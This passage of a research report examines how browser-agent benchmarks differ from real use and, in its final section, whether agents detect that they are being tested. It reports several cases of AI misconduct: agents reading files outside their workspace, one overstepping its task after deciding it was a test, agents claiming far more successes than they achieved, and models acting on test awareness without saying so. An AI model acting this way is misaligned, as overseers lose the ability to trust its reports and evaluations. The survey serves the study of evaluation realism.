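Differences in what the loaded pages contained were more common. The researchers counted the requests that each page sent to outside domains, and treated a domain as affected if one browser sent it at least about 1.4 times as many requests as the other. On the home connection, almost 19 percent of advertising and tracking domains were affected. The disguised browser sent more requests to 9.8 percent of the domains, and the headless one sent more to 8.9 percent, although the paper's introduction describes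 all the affected domains as ones that the headless browser missed. One explanation the researchers offer is that some advertisers avoid suspected bots, and others take their place.

The network address also affected traffic. With the disguised browser, 5.4 percent of advertising and tracking domains received more traffic from the home connection than from the cloud, and 2.9 percent received less. Expedia.com and hotels.com were among the well-known domains that received more traffic both when the browser was disguised and when it used the home address. This does not show that either company displayed different prices, but Jueckstock and colleagues suspect that businesses with valuable and changing price data are especially wary of bots. An agent has to visit these businesses' sites to compare fares.

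Gundelach and colleagues cite a more recent study that supports this. In that 2025 study, Annamalai and colleagues found that automated visits missed up to 45 percent of the sites where real users encountered fingerprinting, the collection of browser details to recognize a visitor. The main reasons were bot detection and consent banners that the crawlers did not get past.

Such differences could make a test easier than real use, for example if a missing advertisement leaves the agent with one less thing to close or click by mistake. They could also make it harder, or even impossible if the list of fares is missing. The privacy studies counted scripts and requests, so they don't show how often either happens to an agent.

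Some sites now openly offer AI systems a different version of their pages. Cloudflare's Markdown for Agents supplies pages as Markdown, a plain-text format with simple marks for headings and links, which saves bandwidth and tokens according to the company's changelog. Cloudflare's *Tools to prepare your site for the agentic Internet* (2026) introduced a chart that compares the formats AI systems request with those a site supplies. A text version suits a chatbot that only reads a page but is less useful to an agent that must operate a date picker, so a browser agent will usually still load the ordinary page.

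There is little evidence about websites altering pages specifically for browser agents. Research on cloaking, which means showing different content to different kinds of visitors at the same address, has focused on attacks and on defenses against unwanted bots. Nobody seems to have measured how often ordinary shops and airlines show AI agents different prices, products or forms than they show people.

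### Cloudflare's 2026 rules for agents

Website operators can set their own policies on agents, but many rely on the defaults of the company that filters their traffic. Cloudflare, one such company, changed its options in July 2026. Its *Block AI Bots* divides AI traffic into three categories: search crawlers, crawlers that collect training data, and agents that act for a person in real time, including browser agents. A site can allow each category, block it everywhere or block it only on pages with advertisements.

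Cloudflare also announced that from September 15, new sites would by default allow search crawlers but block agents and training crawlers on pages with ads. Existing free-plan customers who had not changed their settings would move to the same defaults, according to Search Engine Journal. According to The Decoder, Cloudflare reasons that ads indicate that a site's owner wants human visitors.

*Millions of websites could start blocking AI bots today* (Lacsina, September 15) described the rules as changing that day. *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Cloudflare dropped one part of the plan, which would have blocked Google's search crawler on sites that refuse AI training. That part concerned crawlers that serve both search and training, not browser agents. There appear to be no public figures on how many sites now block agents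 under the default.

In the flight example, the default would probably not affect the airline's own booking page, which is unlikely to carry outside advertising, but it could stop an agent that first compares fares on an ad-funded travel site. The same agent might therefore score differently on the same pages in August and October.

The rules only affect agents that Cloudflare recognizes. Wang and colleagues tested the company's free controls before it introduced the new categories, so their finding that the controls blocked one agent in seven may no longer hold. In November, Cloudflare began letting sites set separate rules for each of the most common personal agents. It also began showing some customers which AI assistant had made a login or sign-up request. According to the Cloudflare changelog, requests from assistants that Cloudflare does not recognize "appear as ordinary traffic".

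Websites may also start to give more weight to where an agent runs. On November 5 Cloudflare published a position paper on agents and announced a coalition to develop standards for them. The paper deals mainly with agents hosted away from the user's device and treats those in a person's own browser separately, according to *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026). If websites adopt that division, the same model could face different rules in a provider's cloud browser than as an extension in the user's Chrome.

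Cloudflare has a commercial interest in how websites treat agents, since it sells bot detection to websites and services to the people who build agents. Its *Everything we launched during Agents Week* lists a browser designed for agents among the company's new products. Constantin (2026), in *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline to pay up*, reports that the company announced the new blocking rules together with a plan to pay publishers whose content shapes an AI answer. Blocking agents by default makes paid access more valuable, which is a reason to be cautious about Cloudflare's account of the harm that agents cause. University researchers measured the block rates from Nuremberg, so those rates do not depend on Cloudflare's account.

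### Signed agents

Agents could prove who they are instead of leaving websites to guess. Under Web Bot Auth, an agent's operator signs its requests with a secret key, and the website or its filtering company checks the signature with a matching public key. Only the holder of the secret key can produce the signature, whereas anyone can copy a browser's name into a header. Cloudflare has a "signed agents" category for this purpose. According to its *The age of agents*, the platform that runs the agent's browser must sign the requests, and the agent must follow Cloudflare's policy.

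The scheme is voluntary, and Wang and colleagues list Atlas, Browser Use, Comet and Skyvern among the agents that did not take part. Participating agents can choose which requests to sign. An extension in a person's own browser also fits the scheme less easily, because there is no remote platform between it and the website. A valid signature identifies the operator, but the site still decides whether to let the agent in, and Manus was blocked because it could be identified.

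Agent Community, a critic of Cloudflare's program, objects that one company controls the list. Operators have to apply and reach a minimum volume of traffic, and Cloudflare removes those that become inactive. These rules could make tests less realistic, because a commercial agent with millions of users can qualify easily, while a research harness that makes a few hundred visits a month probably can't. A site that trusts signed agents might therefore admit the commercial agent but block the harness used to test it.

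A harness could avoid this by running on a platform that already signs its requests. Cloudflare says its crawling service, for example, loads pages in a headless browser and counts as a signed agent. A site that accepts signatures could admit that headless browser and challenge an unsigned browser running in a visible window. As signatures spread, whether a browser is headless may become a poorer predictor of how a site will respond.

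### Why blocked sites are not a random loss

The Nuremberg results show that sites do not block tests at random, so the sites that remain are not a random sample. Gundelach and colleagues found that whether a site blocked a visit depended heavily on which company carried its traffic and hardly at all on its popularity. At least one of the four browsers was blocked on 37 percent of the sites behind Cloudflare, 26 percent of those behind Akamai, 16 percent of those on Amazon's network, and 5 percent of those on Google's.

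Cloudflare accounts for 14.5 percent of the address records of the 1,000 most popular sites and 37.6 percent of those of the top million. An agent tested only on famous websites may therefore encounter fewer of Cloudflare's checks than one that a customer also uses on the websites of small shops and local hotels.

Sites that block the test browser may also be harder for agents in other ways. In an invented example, a live-site test has 100 tasks. Forty are on sites with strict bot detection, where logins and payment forms are common. The agent would complete half of these tasks if it could load the pages. The other 60 tasks are on simpler sites, where it would complete 80 percent. Half of the strict sites block the browser.

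| How the tester treats blocked tasks | Tasks completed | Reported success |
|---|---|---|
| No blocks, as for a customer whose browser passes | 68 of 100 | 68% |
| Counts them as failures | 58 of 100 | 58% |
| Leaves them out | 58 of 80 | 72.5% |

Counting blocks as failures understates how well the agent works for this customer, and leaving them out overstates it. The tester can avoid both errors by reporting blocks separately, but only after noticing them. At 103 of the 110 Akamai sites that blocked a visit, the error page did not identify a bot-detection vendor, so a tester could easily mistake the block for a broken website.

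Gundelach and colleagues examined 81 papers on web measurement, a neighboring field, from leading conferences and found that 83 percent did not discuss blocking. Only 5 percent gave a blocking rate, and 47 percent did not mention whether the browser was headless.

Statistical correction can't fully make up for losing the sites that blocked the test. A tester could use public address records to look up which company carries each site's traffic, as the researchers did, and give the remaining Cloudflare sites more weight. The researchers' argument that testers can't adjust their sample, because they don't know the company before they visit a site, therefore seems too pessimistic. But the weighting would work only if the remaining sites resembled the ones that blocked the test, and they may not. Operators using the same company choose different settings, and an airline that guards its fares and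 payment pages has more reason to choose strict ones than a site that only publishes opening hours.

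## Do task success rates hold up outside the test environment?

Success rates for browser agents often change by tens of percentage points from one test to another. Some of the largest drops occurred between two tests that both used live sites, so moving from a sandbox to live sites cannot explain them. Most published comparisons changed the tasks, the scoring or the agent's software along with the websites. In the few experiments that changed one condition at a time, the effects ranged from almost nothing to the loss of nearly every success.

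### Recorded pages, simulated sites and live sites

The simplest test design uses recorded pages. Mind2Web, a dataset from 2023, contains 2,350 tasks that people carried out on 137 websites, with saved copies of the pages. The agent receives one saved page at a time and picks the next action, and the scorer compares it with the person's action. Xue, Qi and colleagues point out in *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) that the agent can only follow the route the person took. If the person reached flights to Lisbon through a menu and the agent chooses the search box, it loses credit for a step that might have worked on the real site.

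An agent can take any route through a simulated site, but modern websites are difficult to copy in full, so simulated benchmarks cover few sites. WebArena, for example, has 812 tasks on five sites. Live sites offer the most variety, but researchers have the least control over them.

| Design | What the tester controls | What the test usually omits |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded pages | Every page the agent sees | Other routes, and the results of the agent's own actions |
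| Simulated sites | Content, starting state, faults and scoring | Bot detection, real accounts, most kinds of website |
| Live sites | The task, the agent, the browser and its address | Purchases and other final steps, and often sites that block agents |

Scores are not always lower in more realistic tests. *WebCanvas* (Pan, Kong and colleagues, 2024) tested three models on the same 40 tasks, on both recorded pages and live sites. On the live sites, an agent succeeded if it reached every "key node", a point that any valid route must pass through, such as a correctly filtered list of results.

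| Model | Tasks completed on recorded pages | Tasks completed on live sites |
|---|---|---|
| MindAct, trained on Mind2Web | 4 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| GPT-4 | 2 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

The two general models did better on the real web, probably because the live scoring accepted routes that counted as mistakes in the recorded test. But differences of one to three tasks are weak evidence, and they are hard to attribute to the websites because the scoring rule also changed.

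Live tasks also go out of date, so an agent may fail one without making a mistake. When Pan and colleagues checked 780 Mind2Web tasks about a year after the dataset's release, 96 no longer worked. Xue and colleagues later checked 650 and found that 47 percent had become impossible or had outdated recorded solutions.

### The drop from WebVoyager to Online-Mind2Web

WebVoyager, a benchmark from 2024, has 643 tasks on 15 live websites, including Amazon, ESPN and Google Maps. By early 2025 some developers were reporting success rates near 90 percent on it. Xue and colleagues suspected that these figures were too high and built Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 live sites. Most of the tasks come from Mind2Web or its later live version, and the team wrote 75 new ones. They left out ambiguous tasks, tasks that no longer worked, and websites with strong bot protection.

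The researchers tested six agents. They started each run on the right website and told the agents not to use Google Search. At least two people judged every run from its actions and screenshots, and a third settled disagreements. *Emergence WebVoyager* lists the WebVoyager scores that the agents' developers reported for three of the six.

| Agent | Developer's score on WebVoyager | Human-judged score on Online-Mind2Web |
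|---|---|---|
| Browser Use | 89% | 30.0% |
| Operator, from OpenAI | 87% | 61.3% |
| Agent-E | 73.2% | 28.0% |

Both benchmarks use live sites, so something else must explain the drop. One possible cause is task difficulty. Xue and colleagues built a simple agent that ran one Google search, opened one result and looked for the answer there. It solved 51 percent of a sample of WebVoyager tasks and 22 percent of a sample of Online-Mind2Web tasks. The agent was the same and people judged both samples, so this difference comes from the tasks. The WebVoyager result also means that an agent could pass about half of that benchmark without operating a website.

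Task length had a large effect within Online-Mind2Web too. The researchers called a task easy if a person needed at most five steps and hard if they needed at least eleven. Operator completed 83.1 percent of the easy tasks, close to its reported 87 percent on WebVoyager, so harder tasks could explain most of its drop. Harder tasks can't explain all of Browser Use's drop, because it completed only 55.4 percent of the easy tasks, according to Steel.dev's *Online Mind2Web*, a list of published scores.

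Developers also removed or changed WebVoyager tasks. Browser Use's developers removed 55 tasks as impossible, but *Emergence WebVoyager* reports that many of them were only difficult. Counting all 55 as failures would lower Browser Use's reported success rate from 89 percent to about 81 percent. Skyvern's developers changed a request for a five-star cookie recipe to one with at least 4.5 stars, which is much easier to find. OpenAI removed some tasks without saying how many, and did not explain how it scored the rest.

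Scoring probably inflated some results as well. WebVoyager's automatic judge reads the agent's final answer, which sometimes describes a success that did not happen. Xue and colleagues found that this judge agreed with people on 74 to 79 percent of runs, depending on the model it used. Browser Use's developers had people recheck the runs that an automatic judge marked as failed or uncertain, but not those it marked as successful, so their corrections could only raise the score.

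The same runs can get very different success rates depending on who or what judges them. On Online-Mind2Web, human judges counted 61.3 percent of Operator's runs as successful. WebJudge, Xue and colleagues' automatic judge, counted 71.8 percent when it used GPT-4o and 58.3 percent when it used o4-mini. In a sandbox, automatic scoring can also miss many successes. On a set of WebArena runs by an agent using Claude 3.7, people counted 55.1 percent as successful, while the benchmark's rule-based checks counted 30.8 percent. If the agent performed equally well in real use, a company that compared the rule-based score with human-judged results from that use would see a large improvement that came entirely from the scoring.

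*Emergence WebVoyager* retested Operator on a revised set of 535 tasks covering the same kinds of websites, with two people judging each run. Operator scored 68.6 percent, down from 87 percent on the original set. The researchers had replaced the easiest tasks, about 15 percent of the original set, but even if Operator had solved all of those and failed every replacement, it would still have scored about 72 percent. The drop was therefore probably also due to other changes, such as requiring the agent to use the named website and defining success more strictly.

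### Scores since 2025

Newer agents score far above the earlier results of around 30 percent. Careerflow's *Assessing the Real State of Web Agents*, an undated page, lists human-judged results on Online-Mind2Web of 97.7 percent for the agent Hark Handoff and 97.3 percent for Yutori's Navigator n1.5. A preview of Navigator from November 2025 had scored 78.7 percent. Steel.dev lists 93 percent for GPT-5.4, which OpenAI reported, and 97 percent for Browser Use's cloud agent, which Browser Use reported using its own judge.

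These scores come from live websites and are higher than many scores on simulated ones. *StressWeb* and *WebForge*, for example, report no model above 76 percent, though both tested models from 2025. It is therefore no longer safe to assume that an agent will do worse on a live website than on a simulated one, and its success depends at least as much on the tasks as on whether the website is live.

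A score of 97 percent still doesn't mean that an agent will complete 97 percent of its user's requests. The benchmark leaves out the websites most likely to block an agent. Its tasks have been public since 2025. The OSU NLP Group, which maintains the benchmark, asks developers not to train on the tasks, but outsiders can't easily check whether they comply. Careerflow sells the human evaluations required for a place on the leaderboard, so it has a financial interest in the benchmark's reputation. Independent tests by Princeton HAL might have confirmed the rise in scores, but according to its *Online Mind2Web*, the group has paused adding new models to concentrate on measuring reliability.

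### Everyday tasks that change something

Most tasks in these live benchmarks require an agent to find something, not to make a purchase or submit a form. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on tasks such as ordering goods, booking appointments and applying for jobs. It includes 153 tasks on 144 live sites. A person first completed each task and identified the request that would make it final. When an agent later sent that request, the researchers' software recorded its contents and blocked it before it reached the website. The agent therefore used the real site up to the last click without placing an order.

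Eight models ran in the same harness, OpenClaw, which controlled Chromium in an isolated container with a fresh profile for each run. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed the most tasks, 33.3 percent, while Qwen 3.5 completed 26.1 percent and GPT-5.4 completed 6.5 percent. Sixty-eight of the tasks were not solved by any model. On travel tasks, the two best models each completed 30.8 percent and GLM-5 completed none, but the percentages imply that there were only 13 such tasks.

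Zhang and colleagues describe agents scoring much lower on live sites than the same agents did on WebArena and on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks. They took the WebArena and OSWorld scores from other reports rather than rerunning the models. The tasks, websites, agent software and scoring all differed, so the comparison can't show that moving to live sites caused the drop.

OpenAI reported a 93 percent success rate for GPT-5.4 on Online-Mind2Web, while ClawBench found 6.5 percent, although both tests used live sites. In ClawBench the model averaged only 13 tool calls per task, and 85 of its 153 runs ended because the agent quit. Something about this combination of model, harness and tasks made it stop early. The judge is unlikely to explain the low score, since people who reviewed the same runs passed 8.5 percent.

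Many failures came at the last step. Six of the eight models often reached the final confirmation page but did not press the button. Some of these runs might succeed in a product that asks its user to confirm at that point. Other failures would remain, such as the repeated attempts to get past bot detection.

ClawBench also excludes some of the hardest parts of ordinary use: tasks that require a code sent to a phone, a government ID check, or a real payment that the researchers could not safely intercept. The 33 percent figure may therefore be too low for a supervised agent in a familiar browser, and too high for an unsupervised one that must handle those steps. The figure also comes from models available in April 2026, and newer ones may do much better.

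### Adding faults to controlled tests

Comparing benchmarks changes too many things at once. Two projects instead kept the tasks, agents and scoring the same and made the websites behave worse.

In *WAREX*, Kara, Faisal and Nath (2025) placed a proxy, a program that passes on web traffic and can alter it, between the agent and the website. To simulate a network error, the proxy waited ten seconds and returned an error page. To simulate a server error, it returned the code a website sends when something goes wrong on its side. In both cases, a person would normally reload the page. The researchers tested one GPT-4o-based agent on each of three benchmarks: WebArena, WebVoyager, and REAL, a set of replicas of popular websites. They then repeated the tests with an added instruction to refresh the page after an error.

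| Success rate | WebArena | REAL | WebVoyager |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 12.4% | 17.0% | 42.0% |
| Network error | 3.7% | 4.5% | 2.0% |
| Network error, with instruction | 7.1% | 3.6% | 41.0% |
| Server error | 5.3% | 7.1% | 30.0% |
| Server error, with instruction | 9.0% | 8.9% | 41.0% |

Network errors removed most successes on all three benchmarks. On WebArena, the average run shrank from 12.6 steps to 3.2 because the agent quickly declared the task impossible. One added instruction almost fully restored the WebVoyager agent's results but did little on REAL. The table comes from the paper's appendix. The main text reports a much smaller gain for the WebVoyager agent after server errors, so the size of that gain is uncertain.

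The results show what happens after a fault, but not how often faults occur. If one task in 50 hit a network error like the one in the test, the WebVoyager agent's overall success rate would fall from 42 to about 41.2 percent, a drop most users wouldn't notice. The effect on an airline's customers could be larger during a busy sale, when many sessions hit errors at the same time.

Kara and colleagues also delayed the scripts that make buttons and images work. This had almost no effect on WebVoyager's live sites. The simulated sites load fewer scripts, so each delay disrupted more of the page. The same fault may therefore disrupt a simulated site and a live one to different degrees.

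*StressWeb* covers a wider range of disturbances. It tested eight models on 149 tasks across ten generated websites, using a clean version and six altered ones. Scripts checked whether the agent reached certain checkpoints in each task, such as filling in a form correctly. The table shows the average share of checkpoints the eight models passed.

| Version of the websites | Checkpoints passed |
|---|---|
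| Clean | 54% |
| Extra and misleading page code | 50% |
| Random failure of clicks and typing | 46% |
| Rotated, moved or resized elements | 46% |
| Pop-ups | 43% |
| Some buttons need a double click, and the page explains this | 31% |
| Some buttons need a double click, without explanation | 26% |

Graduate students completed every task in all seven versions, usually with only a few more steps, so the altered sites were still usable. The largest drop came from the least realistic change, requiring a double click to continue, which very few websites do. The random failures affected 35 percent of actions, far more than on a normal website. Agents lost about a fifth of the checkpoints to pop-ups. This is probably the most useful of these results for predicting ordinary use because pop-ups are common on the real web, though they vary in how hard they are to close.

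The disturbances also made the agents' own reports less reliable. In the worst case, an agent claimed about five times as many successes as it had achieved. A false "Your flight is booked" message would hurt a user more than a reported failure, because a user who knows the booking failed can try to book the flight another way.

### From generated sites to real ones

*WebForge* contains 934 tasks on generated websites with text and images from real sites, and it discusses how well success on these imitations predicts success on real websites. The researchers ran their models in a browser with a visible window but did not test the same tasks on live sites.

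As evidence that its results hold up elsewhere, *WebForge* cites another benchmark that ranks models in a similar order. On *WebForge*'s sites, Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.9 percent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 69.9 percent and GPT-5.2 scored 59.5 percent. A benchmark from the company Browser Use, with 100 hard tasks from other collections, also put Gemini 3 Pro first and Claude Sonnet 4.5 second, with GPT-5 third. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because three models would end up in the same order by chance one time in six, and GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 are different models. *WebForge* acknowledges that it did not formally study the correlation.

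Models may also have higher success rates on tasks written by themselves or by other models in their family. In the paper's worked example, Gemini 3 Pro drafted the task and a Claude model refined it, and models from these two families took the top two places. The agreement with Browser Use's ranking is some evidence against this explanation.

The sites also have no server behind them, so they can't reproduce flight availability that changes while the agent is choosing. An agent might complete every booking on a generated site and still fail on a real one because the airline sells the last cheap seat before the agent reaches the payment page.

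*WebAnything* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes software that visits a real website, records how it looks and responds, and builds a copy that testers can reset. Training a small model on 5,856 runs raised its success rate by 9.9 percentage points on REAL and by 13.3 points on a checked version of WebArena, so what the model learned was useful beyond the training sites. But REAL and WebArena are also simulated, and a gain from training doesn't show that an agent succeeds as often on a copied site as on the original.

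### Location, setup and repeated runs

Location can change what a live site shows. According to *Emergence WebVoyager*, ESPN may hide some sports from its homepage depending on the visitor's country, Amazon may change the language, and sites in the European Union often show consent banners that an agent has to close. Agent-E's developers ran WebVoyager from India and Runner H's developers ran it from the United States, while most other developers did not report a location. Agent-E's developers counted CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to stop programs, as failures, and many others did not report how they handled them.

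These differences plausibly affect scores, but *Emergence WebVoyager* doesn't measure how much. It recommends using an American address for every run, which makes runs easier to compare but the results less informative for a customer in Portugal. Pan and colleagues also name location as an influence and advise testers to keep it constant.

Operator's success rate varied widely by website. In the *Emergence WebVoyager* test, it completed every task on Apple's site but 35 percent of those on Booking.com, where it had to search by date and filter hotels. An average across 15 websites can therefore be a poor guide for someone who mainly wants to book travel.

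Pan and colleagues tested six models three times each on 104 live tasks to measure variation between runs. GPT-4 averaged 23.1 percent with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, and Mixtral averaged 17.3 percent with a standard deviation of 4.0. Two Mixtral runs could therefore easily differ by five points with no change in the setup. A developer who ran Mixtral once in headless mode and once with a visible window might mistake such a difference for an effect of the browser.

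The agent's software matters too. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports tests of 12 models on Online-Mind2Web with two agent programs. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 40.0 percent of the tasks with Browser Use and 36.7 percent with SeeAct, a simpler program from 2024. The ten-task gap may be chance, but the Browser Use runs cost about $1,577, compared with $246 for SeeAct.

### Do rankings survive?

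Rankings hold up better than success rates, as long as the gaps between agents are large and the tasks are similar. The clearest evidence comes from *StressWeb*, which tested the same eight models under every disturbance. Readers can use its published scores to calculate the rank correlation between the models' order on the clean sites and their order on each altered version. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation.

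The correlation was 0.98 with misleading page code, 0.93 with moved elements or failed actions, and 0.90 with pop-ups. It fell to 0.79 with double clicks that the page explained and 0.73 with unexplained ones. OpenAI's o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro led on the clean sites and stayed among the top three on every altered version. The order was less stable in the middle of the table. GPT-5.2 was fourth on the clean sites but seventh with unexplained double clicks, while Claude Opus 4.5 rose from fifth to a tie for second.

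A change in scoring can reorder agents even if their behavior stays the same. When people judged the WebArena runs that Xue and colleagues rescored, GPT-4o ranked second and Qwen2.5-VL third, but the two swapped places under the benchmark's rules. On Online-Mind2Web, Steel.dev lists human-judged scores of 61 percent for Claude 4.0 and 55 percent for Claude 4.5, while WebJudge gave Claude 4.0 47.7 percent and Claude 4.5 59.3 percent.

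The mix of tasks can have the same effect. Claude 3.7 beat Operator on the easy tasks of Online-Mind2Web, 90.4 to 83.1 percent, but lost overall, 56.3 to 61.3 percent. Neither gap is large enough to rule out chance. With 300 independent tasks, two agents near 60 percent must differ by about eight points for the difference to be statistically significant by the usual test. The four weakest agents in that study scored between 28.0 and 30.7 percent, so their order is very weak evidence of which is better.

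Agents' rankings can change more when the tests differ more. MindAct came first on recorded pages and last on live sites in a small comparison by Pan and colleagues. Browser Use was slightly ahead of Operator in the WebVoyager scores reported by their developers, but 31 points behind it on Online-Mind2Web. Gemini 3 Pro beat Gemini 3 Flash on WebForge's generated sites, but on ClawBench the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 9.8 percent of tasks and Gemini 3 Flash completed 19.0 percent. Because the two tests used different versions of Pro, this is only a hint that the ranking may change when agents have to complete transactions.

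Some live tests compare agents directly instead of relying on success rates. *BrowserArena* collects tasks from users and runs two agents on each, so both face the web in roughly the same state. It reports that agents repeatedly have trouble with CAPTCHAs, pop-up banners and opening web addresses directly, and that models handle these differently. If so, a sandbox without CAPTCHAs or banners could rank two models wrongly even if it measured their other abilities perfectly.

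### What each comparison held constant

| Comparison | Held constant | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded and live pages, Pan and colleagues | Models, 40 tasks | Pages, freedom to choose a route, scoring |
| WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web, Xue and colleagues | Agents by name, use of live sites | Tasks, websites, use of search, scoring, possibly the model |
| OpenAI's WebVoyager score and *Emergence WebVoyager* | Agent by name, kinds of website | Choice and wording of tasks, scoring, date |
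| ClawBench and earlier scores, Zhang and colleagues | Model by name | Tasks, websites, agent software, scoring |
| Clean and faulty connections, Kara and colleagues | Agent, model, tasks, scoring | One fault |
| Clean and altered sites, *StressWeb* | Models, agent software, tasks, scoring | One disturbance |
| Generated sites and another benchmark, *WebForge* | Two of the models | Tasks, websites, scoring |
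| Two agent programs, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* | Models, tasks, websites | Agent software |

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the browser. The most controlled experiments changed the connection or the website, and comparisons across benchmarks changed nearly everything. Kara and colleagues came closest, though unintentionally. Script delays of more than five seconds clearly hurt the agents that ran on Playwright, while the agent that ran on Selenium, another automation framework, got worse only after 30 seconds. This difference may come from how each framework waits for a page, but the Selenium agent also used a different program and different websites.

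Neither the drops in success rate in this literature nor the high recent scores are therefore evidence of whether an agent does worse in a headless browser than in an ordinary one.

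## Can agents tell that a browsing session is a test?

Language models can often tell a test from ordinary use, usually from the task or the content of the pages and rarely from the headless browser. Most of the evidence comes from chat, coding and simulated office work. In the main documented case from browsing, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 recognized a benchmark called BrowseComp. Recognition affects how well a test predicts real behavior because a model that suspects a test may behave better than it would with a real customer, or worse if it concludes that its actions have no consequences.

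### What the website detects and what the model sees

Most of the signals websites use to detect automation never reach the model. *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (2026), a study of bot defenses, notes that different automation software can leave different traces even when the visible page is the same. For example, the name "HeadlessChrome" is sent to the website's server in the request headers, but it doesn't appear in the screenshot or list of page elements that the model receives. Apart from differences in how the page looks, the model receives the same input as it would from a browser with a window.

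| Detail of the session | Can the website detect it? | Can the model see it? |
|---|---|---|
| "HeadlessChrome" in the headers | Yes | Only if a page displays it |
| navigator.webdriver | Yes | Only if the agent can run scripts |
| Data-center network address | Yes | Only indirectly, such as through a block notice |
| Page address beginning with "localhost" | Yes | Yes, if the harness passes on the address |
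| Passenger named "Test User" | Yes | Yes |
| Account with no history | Yes | Yes, if the agent opens it |
| System prompt and tool descriptions | No | Yes |
| The user's instruction | No, only the resulting actions | Yes |

Signs that software controls the browser don't show that a session is a test, because a customer's agent also works through automation software. For example, BrowserGym passes Playwright's error messages to the model, but a customer's agent may receive similar messages. A CAPTCHA even suggests that the website is real, because simulated sites rarely have one.

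Details that would look odd in a customer's session are better clues, such as an airline site running on "localhost" or an inbox that contains only a booking confirmation. The instruction can also be unusually precise. A customer might ask for "something cheap to Lisbon around the 12th", while a test may specify the date, fare limit, bag and format of the final answer so that a program can score the result.

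### Experiments with cues

Most published experiments that vary such details and measure whether models recognize a test do not involve browsing. For *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) wrote 2,587 pairs of harmful requests. One request in each pair named a plausible website or organization, and the other named an obviously invented one, such as a "mockplatform" address. They then checked the models' written reasoning for signs that the models suspected a test. For the model QwQ, 57 percent of the cases with such signs came from the invented versions and 43 percent from the plausible ones. Realistic addresses would therefore remove only part of the suspicion, perhaps because a harmful request can look like a test by itself.

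Small technical details can also reveal a simulation. *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026) put agents in charge of a simulated habitat and its crew. In early trials, agents noticed placeholder names, and one identified the simulation software from its sensor names and reporting style. Another read files outside its workspace and found the planned attack labeled as test material. The researchers fixed these problems and made the simulated clock advance with each tool call. In the 672 runs they then analyzed, no agent's report said it was in a simulation, though some agents may have suspected it without writing it down. A copied airline site could have similar flaws, such as a comment in the page code or a clock that shows the same minute after 20 clicks.

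Broken tools can also make an agent suspect a test. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) reproduces an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. In one run, the model GLM 5.2 couldn't fetch a file because a proxy had failed, and it concluded that the task was a test. It then tried to solve the task by going beyond what it was supposed to do. A copied website with a "Pay" button that does nothing might lead an agent to the same conclusion, although buttons on real sites sometimes fail too.

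In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) collected records of staff at the UK AI Security Institute using the programming assistant Claude Code. To separate the effect of the task from that of the environment, they then used a harness to simulate the same kinds of tasks, with tools and instructions modeled on the real product. When models saw a real record and a simulated one side by side, most did no better than guessing, and the best identified the simulated one 62 percent of the time.

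The same harness was less convincing when it gave models a chance to sabotage safety research. All the models Souly and colleagues tested on this comparison rated those sessions as more test-like than real use. A good copy of the environment was enough for ordinary tasks but could not make an unusual task look ordinary. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports a similar result in simulated workplaces, where whether models recognized a test depended on how plausible the task was, not on how realistic the scenario was. By analogy, a good copy of the airline's site might be convincing for a normal booking, but less so once a page contains an instruction to send the passenger's passport number to a stranger.

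In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried to automatically make simulated safety tests more realistic. A copy of the tested model criticized each planned step of the simulation, another model revised it, and a copy of the tested model chose the most realistic version. The researchers then asked the tested model whether the finished test or a real conversation seemed more realistic. If the imitation were perfect, the model would choose the test about half the time.

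| Model | Standard simulation chosen as more realistic | Improved simulation chosen as more realistic |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

The method helped with every model, but all four could still usually tell which record was the test.

### Reading the model's reasoning or asking it

Researchers most often measure evaluation awareness by having a second model search the tested model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test. Across the sabotage study's scenarios, Souly and colleagues found such signs in 36.3 percent of runs for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 17.1 percent for a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, both with reasoning turned on. In *Trilemma* (2026), a simulation of office workers' AI assistants, a judge model flagged such signs in 140 of 350 agents, including 8 ambiguous cases.

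Simple keyword searches are a poor way to detect whether an agent suspects a test. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) searched 1,680 runs for words about tests, simulations and monitoring, and most matches were ordinary language about the task. A browser agent might likewise write "test" because its user wants to book a blood test. Some providers also encrypt their models' reasoning, so outside researchers can't search it.

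A model may also recognize a test without mentioning it. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained coding models to use Python type hints (optional notes about the kind of data a program handles) more often in tests than in ordinary use. They then replaced parts of the models' reasoning until they could no longer detect any mention of a test. The gap in type hints between tests and ordinary use was still 7.0 percent in one model and 65.3 percent in another.

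*Measuring non-verbalised eval awareness*, a study of similar models, found that when the models recognized a test, they normally said so nearly every time. When told to answer without reasoning, however, they could act on that recognition without mentioning it. This is a problem for browser tests because an agent may return little more than "click element 169", which leaves a judge almost no text to check for signs of recognition.

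Researchers can also ask a model whether an interaction was a test, but its answers can contradict its spontaneous comments. This happened when the UK AI Security Institute compared two versions of Claude Opus. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports the figures.

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the test when asked afterward | 12.5% | 45.5% |
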